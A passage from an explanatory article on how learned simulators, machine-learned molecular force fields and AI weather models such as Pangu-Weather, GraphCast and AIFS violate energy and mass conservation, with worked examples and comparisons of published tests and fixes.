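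Masters and colleagues recommend checking important predictions for overlapping atoms and implausible charges, then testing them with physics simulations. Their pocket tests can also serve as a control that takes little effort. After predicting a new drug's position, a chemist can fill the pocket with phenylalanine and run the model again. If the predicted position doesn't change, the original prediction may still be correct, but it is not evidence that the residues in the pocket hold the drug there.

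## Learned simulators that create energy

A learned simulator predicts how a physical system moves. It takes the system's current state, predicts the state a moment later and uses that prediction as its next input. If each prediction adds a little energy, the gains can build up over thousands of steps, even though every step looks accurate.

### A pendulum with friction

Qin and colleagues studied a very simple case, a pendulum that friction slows down. They described its state by its horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω. Its energy is

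E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is the mass, l the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the energy due to height and the second is the energy of motion. Friction only removes energy, so the predicted next state (w′, h′, ω′) must satisfy

E(w′, h′, ω′) ≤ E(w, h, ω).

They used the MuJoCo physics engine to generate 90,000 pairs of states a tenth of a second apart. They trained networks with only 120 weights on 63,000 of the pairs and kept the other 27,000 for testing.

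For each test state, they asked whether the rule holds everywhere in a small box around it, where each of the three entries can change by up to δ. For the half-metre pendulum, δ = 0.02 allows a change of up to 1 centimetre in position and 0.2 radians per second in angular velocity. The box also contains positions slightly off the circle on which the pendulum swings, so some counterexamples may be states that no real pendulum can have.

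### Climbing towards a counterexample

The falsification search maximises F, the energy of the predicted state minus the energy of the current one. In an invented example, the state is a single number, the speed v of a wheel slowed by friction, and the energy is v² in suitable units. Suppose a network predicts the next speed as y = 0.5v + 0.4. Then F = y² − v². At v = 1 the prediction is 0.9 and F is −0.19, which satisfies the rule that energy must not increase. The search covers speeds from 0.7 to 1.3.

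1. The slope of F is 2y × 0.5 − 2v, or y − 2v. At v = 1 it is −1.1, so F grows as v falls.
2. The search moves v by 0.2 times the slope, from 1 to 0.78. The prediction is now 0.79, so the wheel has sped up. F is 0.016, and v = 0.78 is a counterexample.
3. A further step would take v to 0.626, which is outside the range, so the search returns it to 0.7. There F is 0.0725, the largest violation in the range.

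For the pendulum, the computer calculates three slopes, one for each entry of the state, and moves all three entries at once. Qin and colleagues restarted the search from 20 random points to reduce the risk of getting stuck at a minor peak.

### Proving a rule that contains squares

The rule holds throughout the narrower range from 0.9 to 1.1, because the prediction is below v whenever v is above 0.8. Interval bounds can't prove this, because they combine the highest prediction, 0.95, with the lowest speed, 0.9, and so show only that F is at most 0.9025 − 0.81 = 0.0925.

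A convex relaxation keeps the link between v and y and loosens only the squares. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Maximising a linear expression over such a region is much easier than the original problem, because there are no minor peaks to get stuck on. The proof for the wheel has three steps:

1. Replace v² and y² with new unknowns V and Y, so that the expression to maximise is Y − V, which is linear.
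2. Require V to be at least v², and Y to lie on or below the straight line that joins the ends of the curve y². For y between l and u, this line is (l + u)y − lu. Here l = 0.85 and u = 0.95, so Y ≤ 1.8y − 0.8075.
3. Keep the equation y = 0.5v + 0.4. Then Y − V is at most 0.9v − 0.0875 − v², which is largest at v = 0.9, where it equals −0.0875.

The true values of v² and y² satisfy all the loosened conditions, so the true maximum of F can't exceed −0.0875, which proves the rule for every speed in the range. Like interval bounds, the method is sound but incomplete. A positive relaxed maximum would have neither proved nor disproved the rule, because Y might differ from y² at the point where that maximum occurs.

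The pendulum network also contains ReLUs, and the relaxation replaces each ReLU's bent graph with a triangle that encloses it. If a unit's input a lies between −1 and 1, the relaxation requires its output to be at least 0, at least a and at most (a + 1)/2. At a = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5, and this slack grows with the size of the box. Some rules contain products of two different entries. Qin and colleagues bound each product with linear inequalities and add one condition that constrains all the products jointly. For the pendulum, adding this condition let them verify only 0.9% more of the test points in small boxes and 4.8% more in larger ones.

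The share of test points that obey the rule lies between the share proved to obey it using the relaxation and the share for which the search found no counterexample. Qin and colleagues also tried a rule that limits the expected error when a network reads two handwritten digits and a program adds them. The two shares differed by less than 1.5 percentage points for small pixel changes, but by about 13 for larger ones.

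### The proofs against a fine grid

A pendulum state has only three entries, so Qin and colleagues could compare the relaxation with a grid of about 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the rule held at every grid point for 73.98% of the test states, and the relaxation proved it for 70.00%. For about a quarter of the test states, the network created energy somewhere within 1 centimetre and 0.2 radians per second of the state. The 73.98% is an upper limit because a grid can miss violations between its points, although Qin and colleagues call the check exhaustive. The relaxation was about ten times faster than the grid check, but at a radius of 0.06 the gap between their results widened to 22.05 percentage points.

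They then compared two networks. They trained one only to minimise prediction error. For the other, they added a penalty for the difference between the predicted and true energy of the next state, and for any rise in energy from the current state to the predicted one.

| | Trained on prediction error only | Trained with the energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Error on test data | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Test points proved at radius 0.06 | 34.53% | 64.16% |
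| Forecast over 200 steps (20 seconds) | Drifts from the true path and keeps swinging | Follows the true path much more closely and comes to rest |

The first network was slightly more accurate than the second, though Qin and colleagues describe their accuracy as similar. A developer who looked only at the test error would therefore have chosen the worse simulator.

The rule is unproved at the remaining 65.47% of the first network's test points, but it doesn't necessarily fail at all of them. The grid results give a better estimate. The paper attributes these results to the network with the energy penalty, but then the share of points where the grid found no violation would be 64.16 + 22.05, or about 86%, at radius 0.06, higher than the 73.98% at radius 0.02. This is impossible, because enlarging a box can only add violations. The figures fit the first network, for which the share would be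 about 57%, leaving real violations near the other 43% or so of its test points.

The forecasts are weaker evidence because Qin and colleagues show only one trajectory for each network. The energy penalty probably improved both the proofs and the forecast, so the comparison doesn't show that networks with a higher share of proved points generally forecast better.

### Forces that do work around a loop

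Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the force on each atom, moving the atoms forward in time by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) and repeating this millions of times. Computing exact forces from quantum mechanics is slow, so researchers train networks to predict them.

The true forces are the downhill slopes of a single function, the potential energy V, which depends on the positions of all the atoms. Such forces are called conservative because they do no net work when the atoms move along any path and return to where they started, since V returns to its starting value. A network that outputs the forces directly does not derive them from such a function.

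The force F = k(−y, x) on a particle in a plane always points anticlockwise around the origin. If the particle moves around the unit circle with position (cos t, sin t), then in a short time dt it moves by (−sin t, cos t)dt. The force there is k(−sin t, cos t), so the work is k(sin² t + cos² t)dt = k dt. Over a full turn, t goes from 0 to 2π, and the total work is 2πk. The particle gains this much energy each time it returns to its starting point.

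The slopes of the force reveal the fault without a trip around the circle. For a conservative force, the slope of the x-component in the y-direction equals the slope of the y-component in the x-direction, because both are the same second derivative of V. Here the first is −k and the second is k. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, turn this into a measure. They collect all such slopes in a matrix J and calculate

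λ = ‖J_anti‖/‖J‖, with J_anti = (J − Jᵀ)/2,

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. λ is 0 for a conservative force and 1 for the circular force above.

Even a small λ can matter. If a spring pulls the particle towards the origin with force −K(x, y) and a network adds a circular force with k = 0.004K, then λ is 0.004, and a particle circling anticlockwise gains about 2.5% of its energy every turn. A particle circling clockwise loses energy, but ordinary motion combines both directions, and the anticlockwise part grows while the clockwise part shrinks.

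### The case for predicting forces directly

Developers accept this risk mainly for speed. To obtain conservative forces, a program runs the network forwards to calculate V, then backwards to calculate the slope of V with respect to each atom's position. The backward run takes one to two times as long as the forward run, so skipping it makes the calculation two to three times faster. Bigi and colleagues timed two versions of a network called PET on 192 atoms of water. One step took 19.4 milliseconds with conservative forces and 8.58 milliseconds with direct ones, so a million steps would take about 5.4 and 2.4 hours respectively.

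*Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, notes that models that predict forces directly sometimes have lower benchmark errors, perhaps because they can fit forces and energies separately. On the water data, however, the direct version of PET had a force error about 30% higher than the version that derives forces from energy.

Networks largely learn rotation from turned copies of the training examples, but energy conservation has no equivalent of a turned copy, because it relates the slopes of the forces to one another rather than the outputs for two versions of one input. Some researchers had hoped that networks would learn conservation from the data in a similar way. Training could in principle penalise λ, but this would take up to three backward passes per atom for every training example, which is too much computation.

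### Water that heats itself

Bigi and colleagues used liquid water to test four models that predict forces directly. PET and SOAP-BPNN were trained for this task, while ORB and Equiformer are general-purpose models. The researchers moved one water molecule along a closed path, rotating and deforming it before returning it to its starting position, with all other atoms fixed. They also simulated isolated water, whose total energy must stay constant.

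| Model | λ | Work around the closed path | Temperature in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, direct | 0.004 | 132 meV | Rises about 7 degrees per picosecond |
| ORB | 0.015 | 15 meV | Rises about 70 degrees per picosecond |
| Equiformer | 0.017 | −241 meV | Rises about as fast as with PET |
| SOAP-BPNN, direct | 0.032 | −410 meV | Rises extremely fast |
| Conservative models | 0 in theory | 0 within rounding | Fluctuates around a steady value |

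A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, and simulations often cover a thousand or more. Typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 millielectronvolts (meV), so an error of 132 meV in one loop is large.

The closed-path test proves that a model is non-conservative, but a single path is a poor measure of how much harm this does. ORB had the smallest error on this path and heated the water ten times as fast as PET. Bigi and colleagues themselves regard the choice of path as arbitrary and prefer to measure the heating. The value of λ is a better guide, though an imperfect one, since Equiformer's is four times PET's and the two heat the water at similar rates. (The closed-path figure for Equiformer also comes from a larger version of the model.)

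The water comparison puts ORB at a slight disadvantage, because it wasn't trained on this data set. But the general-purpose models with direct forces also gained energy in simulations of graphene, aluminium and amorphous carbon, while the conservative ones stayed stable.

### What a thermostat can correct

Most simulations keep the temperature constant, rather than the energy, by using a thermostat, a procedure that keeps adjusting the atoms' speeds. Bigi and colleagues tested whether several thermostats would also remove the unwanted heat, with a target of 300 kelvin (27 °C). The table shows how far the average temperature was from the target. Thermostats with a shorter response time adjust the speeds more strongly.

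| Thermostat | PET, direct | ORB |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on each atom, 1,000 femtoseconds | +12.8 | +51.0 |
| Acts on each atom, 100 femtoseconds | +1.4 | +4.2 |
| Acts on each atom, 10 femtoseconds | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Rescales all speeds together, 10 femtoseconds | +0.3 (hydrogen −4.4, oxygen +9.9) | +1.0 (hydrogen +36.2, oxygen −70) |

Applying the strongest thermostat to each atom gets the temperature right but disturbs the motion so much that molecules diffuse five times more slowly. A chemist would need a correspondingly longer simulation to see the same processes, which cancels the gain in speed. Any rate measured in the water would also be wrong.

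Rescaling all speeds together hardly disturbs the motion, but it corrects only the average temperature. In the last row, hydrogen and oxygen within the same water have different temperatures, which does not happen in real water at equilibrium. Bigi and colleagues found the same fault when they rescaled the speeds to keep the total energy exactly constant, so that simulation would have passed a test of total energy alone.

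A third thermostat damps fast vibrations but has little effect on slow movements. Researchers had used it successfully to control the small errors that come from moving atoms in finite steps. With direct forces it failed badly, and the water reached 524 kelvin with PET and 1,182 kelvin with ORB. The likely reason is that the non-conservative part of the forces fades more slowly with distance than the forces' overall response does. Between atoms about 6 ångströms apart, the two are similar in size. The error is therefore proportionally largest in slow, collective movements of many molecules, which this thermostat barely damps.

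Direct forces can also disrupt the search for a stable structure, in which a program moves the atoms along the forces until the forces vanish. A circular force can keep the atoms moving indefinitely. With a strict stopping criterion and a limit of 1,000 steps, ORB reached a stable structure for 9% of liquid-water samples, compared with 83% and 88% for two conservative models. The two versions of PET differed much less, at 52% and 58%.

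### Using both kinds of force

Bigi and colleagues propose a network that outputs direct forces and an energy from which a program can derive conservative ones. The simulation uses the direct forces most of the time:

1. Calculate both kinds of force and the difference between them.
2. Change the atoms' velocities by half of what this difference would do over eight steps.
3. Move the atoms for eight steps with the direct forces alone.
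4. Calculate the difference again and apply the other half of the correction.

The total push over the eight steps is then close to what the conservative forces would have given. In the water simulations, the temperature stayed steady and was consistent between hydrogen and oxygen, and the results were nearly the same as with conservative forces throughout. The mixed scheme took about 20% longer than direct forces alone, while fully conservative forces took 92% longer. With a correction only every 16 steps, the simulation became unstable because the timing of the corrections interfered with the atoms' vibrations. The scheme offers no guarantee, so it needs testing for each new system.

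Direct forces also speed up training. A network that first learned direct forces and then switched to forces derived from its energy took about a third as long to train as a conservative network trained from scratch, and was as accurate. The finished network can run using only forces derived from its energy, which conserve energy by construction.

Gouraud, Cattin and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping*, use separate networks for the two jobs. A small network with about 287,000 weights supplies direct forces for most steps, and a conservative one with 9.5 million weights corrects it at intervals. They trained the small network to imitate the large one and built it so that its forces on all atoms sum to zero. The simulations ran 15% to 30% faster than with a small conservative network in the same role. *Implicit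 Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) uses a different method and reports faster simulations that conserve energy throughout.

### Larger models

The true forces are conservative, so a direct model should approach conservation as its force errors shrink. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a network of 730 million weights that can produce both kinds of force. On a benchmark of whether proposed materials are stable, the network was right 97.6% of the time with direct forces and 97.7% with conservative ones. For properties that depend on atomic vibrations, its error was 0.197 with direct forces and 0.119 with conservative ones. Vibrations depend on the slopes of the forces, and the violation is in those slopes.

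They found that direct models often did worse in such applications even when their test errors were equal or lower. They recommend using direct forces for the first stage of training, or together with conservative forces.

Direct forces may be good enough for some tasks. *ADAPT* (2025) presents a model with separate networks for forces and energy, and reports that it found stable structures better than a leading conservative model did. This is compatible with ORB's poor results on water because the models, materials and stopping criteria were different. A search for a stable structure also ends after a limited number of steps and doesn't depend on conserving total energy, so small violations have less chance to build up than in a long simulation.

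### Testing a finished model

*Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026), another review, recommends testing direct-force models by measuring the work done around closed paths and the energy drift in isolated systems. It adds that a network can be designed to output forces directly and still be conservative, so the type of output alone doesn't determine whether a model is conservative.

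Neither test requires the true forces. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) describes a related check, which compares a model's force along a line with the slope of the model's own energy. It illustrates the check with two artificial models of a pair of atoms that have identical forces, and so the same force error. Only the first gives an energy that matches those forces, and it scores 1.00 while the second scores 0.43.

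The second model's forces are the exact slopes of the first model's energy, so they would do no net work around a closed path, although the paper calls the model non-conservative. The check detects a mismatch between a model's forces and its reported energy. This matters to a chemist who uses both outputs, but it is a different fault from the one that heats the water, and a thorough test would look for each separately.

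A model that passes all these tests can still be wrong about the real system. Suppose a ball with a mass of 1 oscillates on a spring with a stiffness of 1.2, but a conservative model has learned a stiffness of 1. If the simulated ball is released 1 unit from the centre, its energy by the model's formula stays at exactly 0.5. Its energy by the true formula falls from 0.6 at release to 0.5 as it passes the centre, because the model conserves an energy calculated with the wrong stiffness.

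Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, show that this true energy changes at the rate Σ vᵢ·(Fᵢ − Fᵢ*), where vᵢ is the velocity of atom i, Fᵢ the model's force on it and Fᵢ* the true force. A force error therefore does the most work when it is parallel to the atom's motion and none when it is perpendicular. They simulated a 474-atom boundary between lithium and a battery electrolyte twice, with the same starting positions and total kinetic energy but different directions of motion. After a quarter of a femtosecond, the largest force error was 11.6% higher in one simulation than in the other, but the errors in that simulation had done 36.1% less work.

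## Weather models that drift from conservation laws

Learned weather models are also simulators that use their own output as input. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run one of them, the AIFS, operationally since February 2025. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. That prediction becomes an input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The whole forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

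Most such models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model. AIFS first learns to predict single steps, then trains on its own predictions up to three days ahead. A conventional weather model solves equations for the conservation of momentum, mass and energy, but a network that only learns to match past weather isn't guaranteed to satisfy those laws. As with the pendulum, small errors can build up from step to step.

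### Why training blurs the forecast

Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 40 hectopascals (hPa) at either place A or place B, with equal probability. (Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.) The table compares three forecasts by their expected squared error, summed over both places.

| Forecast | Drop at A | Drop at B | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm at A | 40 | 0 | 1,600 |
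| No storm | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Half a storm at each place | 20 | 20 | 800 |

A forecast of the storm at A is perfect half the time. Otherwise it is wrong at both places, and its squared error is 40² + 40² = 3,200. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The third forecast has the smallest expected error, although it describes weather that cannot happen.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible futures, and the energy it lacks at each scale equals the unpredictable variance at that scale. In the example, the real storm has a squared depth of 1,600 and the blurred one has 20² + 20² = 800, so the forecast lacks half the energy.

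Small features blur first because, by the paper's formula, a 50-kilometre error in position produces about 1,300 times as much squared error for a wave 200 kilometres long as for an equally strong wave of 8,000 kilometres. The paper gives 1,600, using an approximation that is inaccurate for shifts this large. Garg and colleagues ran ten models from 30 start dates. By day five, all seven models that they class as trained on squared error had lost fine detail, regardless of architecture. The other three, which had different training objectives, largely kept it.

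### Rules for an atmosphere

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, present a set of tests for such models. The simplest concerns dry air. Rain and evaporation change the amount of water in the atmosphere, but over ten days the mass of everything else should stay constant. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above, so the mass of dry air is

M = Σ A·(p/g − W),

where the sum runs over all grid cells, A is a cell's area, p its surface pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity and W the mass of water vapour above each square metre. The drift in per cent per day is

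δ = 100·m/M₀,

where m is the slope of a straight line fitted to M over the forecast and M₀ is the mass at the start.

For a typical square metre of the Earth's surface, the surface pressure p is about 98,500 pascals and the mass of water in the air above, W, is about 25 kilograms. Dividing p by 9.807 gives 10,044 kilograms of air, of which 10,019 are dry. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, had a drift of −0.0031% per day, so it lost about 0.3 kilograms of dry air per square metre each day, or 3 kilograms in ten days. The ten-day loss lowers surface pressure by about 0.3 hPa, the same as the drop in pressure from climbing two and a half metres.

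Water and energy need a different test because both enter and leave the atmosphere. The change in water vapour should equal evaporation minus precipitation, and the change in energy should equal the net flow of heat and radiation. Kasteleyn and colleagues could not check these balances because the archive they used lacks some of the flows, so they compared each model's trends with those in ERA5.

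Geostrophic balance links wind to pressure. Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation deflects moving air until it flows along the lines of equal pressure rather than across them. The balanced wind speed is

v = (g/f)·(Δz/Δx),

where Δz is the difference in height of a pressure surface over a distance Δx, and f measures the effect of the rotation. At 45 degrees latitude f is about 0.0001 per second, so a slope of 60 metres over 500 kilometres implies a wind of about 11 metres per second.

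Hydrostatic balance links the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature, because warm air takes up more room. The thickness between pressures p₁ and p₂ is

(RT/g)·ln(p₁/p₂),

where R is the gas constant for dry air and T the layer's mean temperature, adjusted for moisture. Between 850 and 500 hPa, a layer at 270 kelvin is about 4,190 metres thick, and each extra degree adds 15.5 metres.

Real air departs slightly from both balances, especially from the geostrophic one in storms. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore measured how much further each model departs from them than ERA5 does. A difference of zero is ideal, and a negative value means the forecast is more balanced than ERA5.

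### Five models over ten days

The test covered ten-day forecasts from five models, started on each of the 366 days of 2020. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi are purely learned. NeuralGCM is a hybrid of neural networks and a solver for the equations of motion. The IFS is ECMWF's physics-based model. The table gives results over the full ten days, except for the last three rows, which give results on day ten.

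| | IFS | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air, % per day | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 | No data |
| Water against ERA5, % per day | −0.101 | −0.270 | +0.185 | +0.018 | No data |
| Energy against ERA5, % per day | −0.0101 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | +0.0029 | No data |
| Effective resolution, km | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance, m/s | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | −0.50 | +28.79 |
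| Excess hydrostatic imbalance, m²/s² | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −11.9 | −33.6 |

FuXi has no budget results because its archived forecasts lack humidity. Effective resolution is the wavelength below which a forecast keeps less than half of ERA5's wind energy.

The water drifts are the largest. Over ten days, Pangu-Weather's atmosphere dried by 2.7% compared with ERA5, equivalent to about 0.7 millimetres of rain spread over the globe, while GraphCast's became 1.8% moister.

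Kasteleyn and colleagues conclude that the purely learned models struggle to conserve mass and energy, while the hybrid stays stable. The energy row doesn't show such a clear split, because GraphCast, a purely learned model, had the smallest drift of the four models, and the physics-based IFS drifted over four times as fast. The researchers attribute the IFS result to its developers optimising it for accurate forecasts over days, not for budgets over years.

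NeuralGCM's result for dry air is weak evidence too. The archive contains no surface pressure for this model, so the researchers inserted ERA5's pressure at each forecast time. Almost all of the mass in the calculation therefore comes from ERA5, and only the water vapour comes from NeuralGCM. The researchers acknowledge that this is no longer a closed test, but argue that the choice of pressure makes little difference over ten days. They checked this on the IFS, which conserves dry air almost perfectly, so the check can't show whether borrowed pressure would hide a real drift.

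The study also reports drifts over the first 12 hours, which are less reliable. In that check on the IFS, estimating surface pressure from sea-level pressure raised the 12-hour drift in dry air from 0.0004% to 0.0144% per day but left the ten-day drift at 0.0003%.

Effective resolution depends on how much energy a forecast is required to keep. NeuralGCM's 315 kilometres is the shortest wavelength its coarse grid can represent, so it loses little detail over time but starts with less. If the threshold is 90% of the energy instead of half, NeuralGCM's effective resolution on day ten becomes 2,502 kilometres, worse than Pangu-Weather's 1,668. Kasteleyn and colleagues reject the 90% threshold partly because NeuralGCM is known to resolve fine detail, an argument that is close to circular. Even with the same settings, GraphCast's effective resolution is 1,127 kilometres in one place in their paper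 and 1,251 in another.

The measure behind FuXi's implausible-looking geostrophic figure magnifies small errors in height. At 10 degrees latitude, where the test begins, a one-metre error in the height difference between grid points 28 kilometres apart changes the calculated wind by 14 metres per second. Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect that FuXi's forecasts contain artificial noise between neighbouring grid points, which would produce such a figure.

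### More balanced than the real atmosphere

ERA5 itself violates some conservation laws, because the reconstruction is repeatedly corrected with new observations, and each correction can add or remove mass, water or energy. A model that conserved all three exactly could therefore still drift relative to ERA5. Using ECMWF's operational analyses as the reference instead hardly changed the ten-day drifts, but those analyses are also corrected with observations.

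All five models were closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5. For GraphCast, the difference is equivalent to 0.13 degrees in the layer's temperature, or 2 metres in its thickness. Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret this as another effect of smoothing, which removes the irregular motions along with the imbalance. Part of ERA5's imbalance comes from interpolating its data between levels, so some of the gap may not be caused by weather.

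Garg and colleagues found the same pattern using a score from 0 to 1 that combines four kinds of balance. ERA5 scored about 0.55 and Pangu-Weather about 0.63. Garg and colleagues warn that a score well above ERA5's means the motion is too constrained, not more realistic. A test that only rewarded balance would rank a blurred forecast above the real atmosphere, much as a classifier that calls every lesion a mole would pass an invariance test.

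### Weak vertical motion in Pangu-Weather

The earlier criticism came from ECMWF. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined Pangu-Weather, which Huawei researchers trained on 43 years of ERA5 data. The model's grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, but its forecasts lost energy at wavelengths as long as 500 to 700 kilometres.

The wind that departs from geostrophic balance is a small part of the total, but it matters for rain because balanced wind hardly converges or spreads out. Air that converges near the ground has to rise, and rising air forms clouds. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts this unbalanced part weakened faster than the balanced part. Bonavita calculated vertical motion from the forecast winds and found it about 40% weaker over the oceans than in physics-based forecasts at the same nominal resolution. These averages cover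 only a few days in September 2023.

The two later studies disagree about Pangu-Weather's winds. Garg and colleagues, like Bonavita, found them too close to geostrophic balance, while Kasteleyn and colleagues found them further from it than ERA5's winds. Bonavita excluded latitudes within 20 degrees of the equator, while Kasteleyn and colleagues excluded only those within 10 degrees. Including the band from 10 to 20 degrees, where small height errors have the largest effect, may explain the difference.

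Forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023 show the effect on a storm. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa and the IFS predicted 957 hPa. The typhoon reached 944 hPa, so both models predicted too weak a storm, and Pangu-Weather's was barely a typhoon.

Bonavita also tested the idea that the network predicts the average of possible futures. ECMWF produces such an average by running its physics-based model many times from slightly different starting points. After 12 hours, Pangu-Weather was already much smoother than this average at small scales. After five days it had more energy than the average at the scale of large weather systems. Averaging therefore explains only part of the blur. (Bonavita notes that Pangu-Weather's training minimised absolute error, which favours the median instead. If a storm is equally likely in three places, the median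 forecast for each is no storm.)

### Whether the violations spoil a forecast

Despite these faults, Pangu-Weather's forecasts were accurate. In Bonavita's six-month comparison, its errors in pressure patterns, temperature and wind were similar to those of the IFS for the first three days and slightly smaller from day three to day ten. He started both models from the same data, because starting Pangu-Weather from ERA5 would have given it observations from up to six hours later than the IFS had. Some of Pangu-Weather's advantage comes from smoothing, which avoids the double penalty, but Bonavita does not determine how much. The average of ECMWF's many runs, which is also smooth, was significantly more accurate than Pangu-Weather.

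The loss of dry air can't matter much over ten days. GraphCast's loss amounts to about 2.5 metres in the height of a pressure surface near the ground, whereas Garg and colleagues report typical day-ten errors of 65 to 89 metres in the height of the 500 hPa surface. Kasteleyn and colleagues also found that Pangu-Weather's physical violations on a given day were only weakly related to its forecast error. They tested only one model, so their result doesn't show whether models that obey the rules better are generally more or less accurate.

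Smoothing does more damage because it weakens the storms that people need warnings about. In tests by Garg and colleagues, most of the models trained on squared error lost 5% to 15% of their kinetic energy over 15 days. Average error can also hide a severe fault. FuXi and FengWu had competitive errors at several lead times, even though their stability scores imply that their kinetic energy changed by roughly a factor of two. The paper also argues that learned models underestimate record-breaking extremes, and more so the further the record is exceeded. This is partly because the models lack comparable training examples, so enforcing conservation wouldn't fix it by itself.

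In a simulation lasting years, these small drifts would become large. At GraphCast's ten-day rate, the atmosphere would lose about 1.1% of its dry air in a year. Pangu-Weather's energy drift is equivalent to a loss of about 5 watts per square metre, more than the roughly 4 watts that a doubling of carbon dioxide adds. Neither model was built for simulations that long, and nobody knows whether the drifts would continue at the same rate.

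*Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most learned models meant to run for decades include some physical constraints. One of these models, ACE2, enforces conservation of dry air and total water. But the paper cites another learned model that simulated 1,000 years of the present climate stably without any such constraints, so they are not strictly necessary for stability.

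### Changing what training rewards

Changing the training objective can reduce smoothing without a new architecture. Garg and colleagues describe how other researchers retrained GraphCast with an objective that scores the strength of each wave separately from its position. The network could then no longer reduce its penalty for a misplaced storm by weakening the storm. The effective resolution improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres.

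A model that retains its energy can still produce winds that are inconsistent with its pressures. Atlas, an NVIDIA model that generates one possible future instead of an average, kept its fine detail for 15 days, but its balance score fell to about 0.40. The version of AIFS that produces many forecasts also retained its energy, but the random noise that makes the forecasts differ seems to create unrealistic convergence and divergence.

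Subramaniam and colleagues first tried to build hydrostatic balance into a small model with six levels above the lowest one. The network predicted the heights of the pressure surfaces, and a formula calculated the temperature at each level from the heights and the temperature below:

T₂ = 2g(z₂ − z₁)/(R·ln(p₁/p₂)) − T₁.

This failed because errors accumulated on the way up. A 10-metre error in the thickness between 850 and 700 hPa changes T₂ by 3.5 degrees. That temperature error carries over to the next level with the opposite sign, in addition to that level's own error.

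They then used a penalty that stays small for the imbalances common in ERA5 and grows quickly for larger ones. The strictest of three versions worked best. In forecasts from 2017 and 2018, the error in the height of the 850 hPa surface reached 60 metres about a day later than without the penalty. Most of the benefit appeared after a week. A ten-day forecast of Hurricane Irma also had stronger winds with the penalty.

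The penalty improved the long forecasts but increased the single-step error, the usual measure of training progress, for heights at 500 and 250 hPa. In the lowest two layers, the imbalance fell from about 0.7 degrees to less than 0.05, below that of ERA5. The forecasts still became more accurate, so an imbalance smaller than the reference's is not always a sign of harm.

### Enforcing budgets and limits

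*Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) presents another approach, which corrects the totals with add-on modules that make a model of any architecture conserve dry air, moisture and energy. Adding the modules to FuXi improved its rain forecast skill by 5% to 7%, mainly because the moisture module reduced excessive drizzle. The modules did not restore the missing fine-scale energy, since a blurred atmosphere can still have the right total mass.

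Hybrid models such as NeuralGCM get much of their physics from the governing equations. Kasteleyn and colleagues estimate that training NeuralGCM takes about six times as much computation as training GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

The operational AIFS has more modest constraints. An earlier version often predicted negative rainfall, and it sometimes predicted more convective rain (the part of total rain that comes from rising warm air) than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that prevents both errors. A ReLU turns negative rainfall into zero. To calculate convective rain, the layer clips another network output to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by total rain. If the total is 4 millimetres, an output of 0.6 gives 2.4 millimetres of convective rain, while an output of 1.3 is clipped to 1 and gives 4 millimetres.

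Developers can also clip negative values after training, as they did with the earlier AIFS. Including the limit in training also largely removed a false excess of light rain, because the network no longer has to produce exactly zero in dry places. Any negative number it produces is set to zero. Moldovan and colleagues did not consider conservation of mass or energy, so a forecast that satisfies all these limits can still create water.

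*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) extends the limits to waves, sea ice and the sea surface. Sea ice is exactly zero over most of the ocean, and a strict limit has zero gradient for outputs below it, so training gets no signal to correct them. For sea ice, temperature and salinity, the developers therefore trained with a "leaky" limit, which lets a small part of any excess through, and switched to the strict limit for forecasts. Before the strict limit was applied, this network's sea-ice predictions were closer to zero than those of a network trained with the strict limit.

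## Chess engines and language models that contradict themselves

Some answers are much harder to check than Friday's weather forecast, which meteorologists can check on Saturday. Chess programs play so much better than people that no grandmaster can tell whether a position is worth 0.3 or 0.1. A prediction about 2040 can't be checked until then. If a court refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed another crime while free.

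Rules that link several answers can still expose errors in such cases. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one estimate is wrong. The size of a contradiction also shows how large the error must be at minimum. If two answers that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. Fluri and colleagues used their P-and-Q rules to test models on all three kinds of question.

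### Four rules for a chess engine

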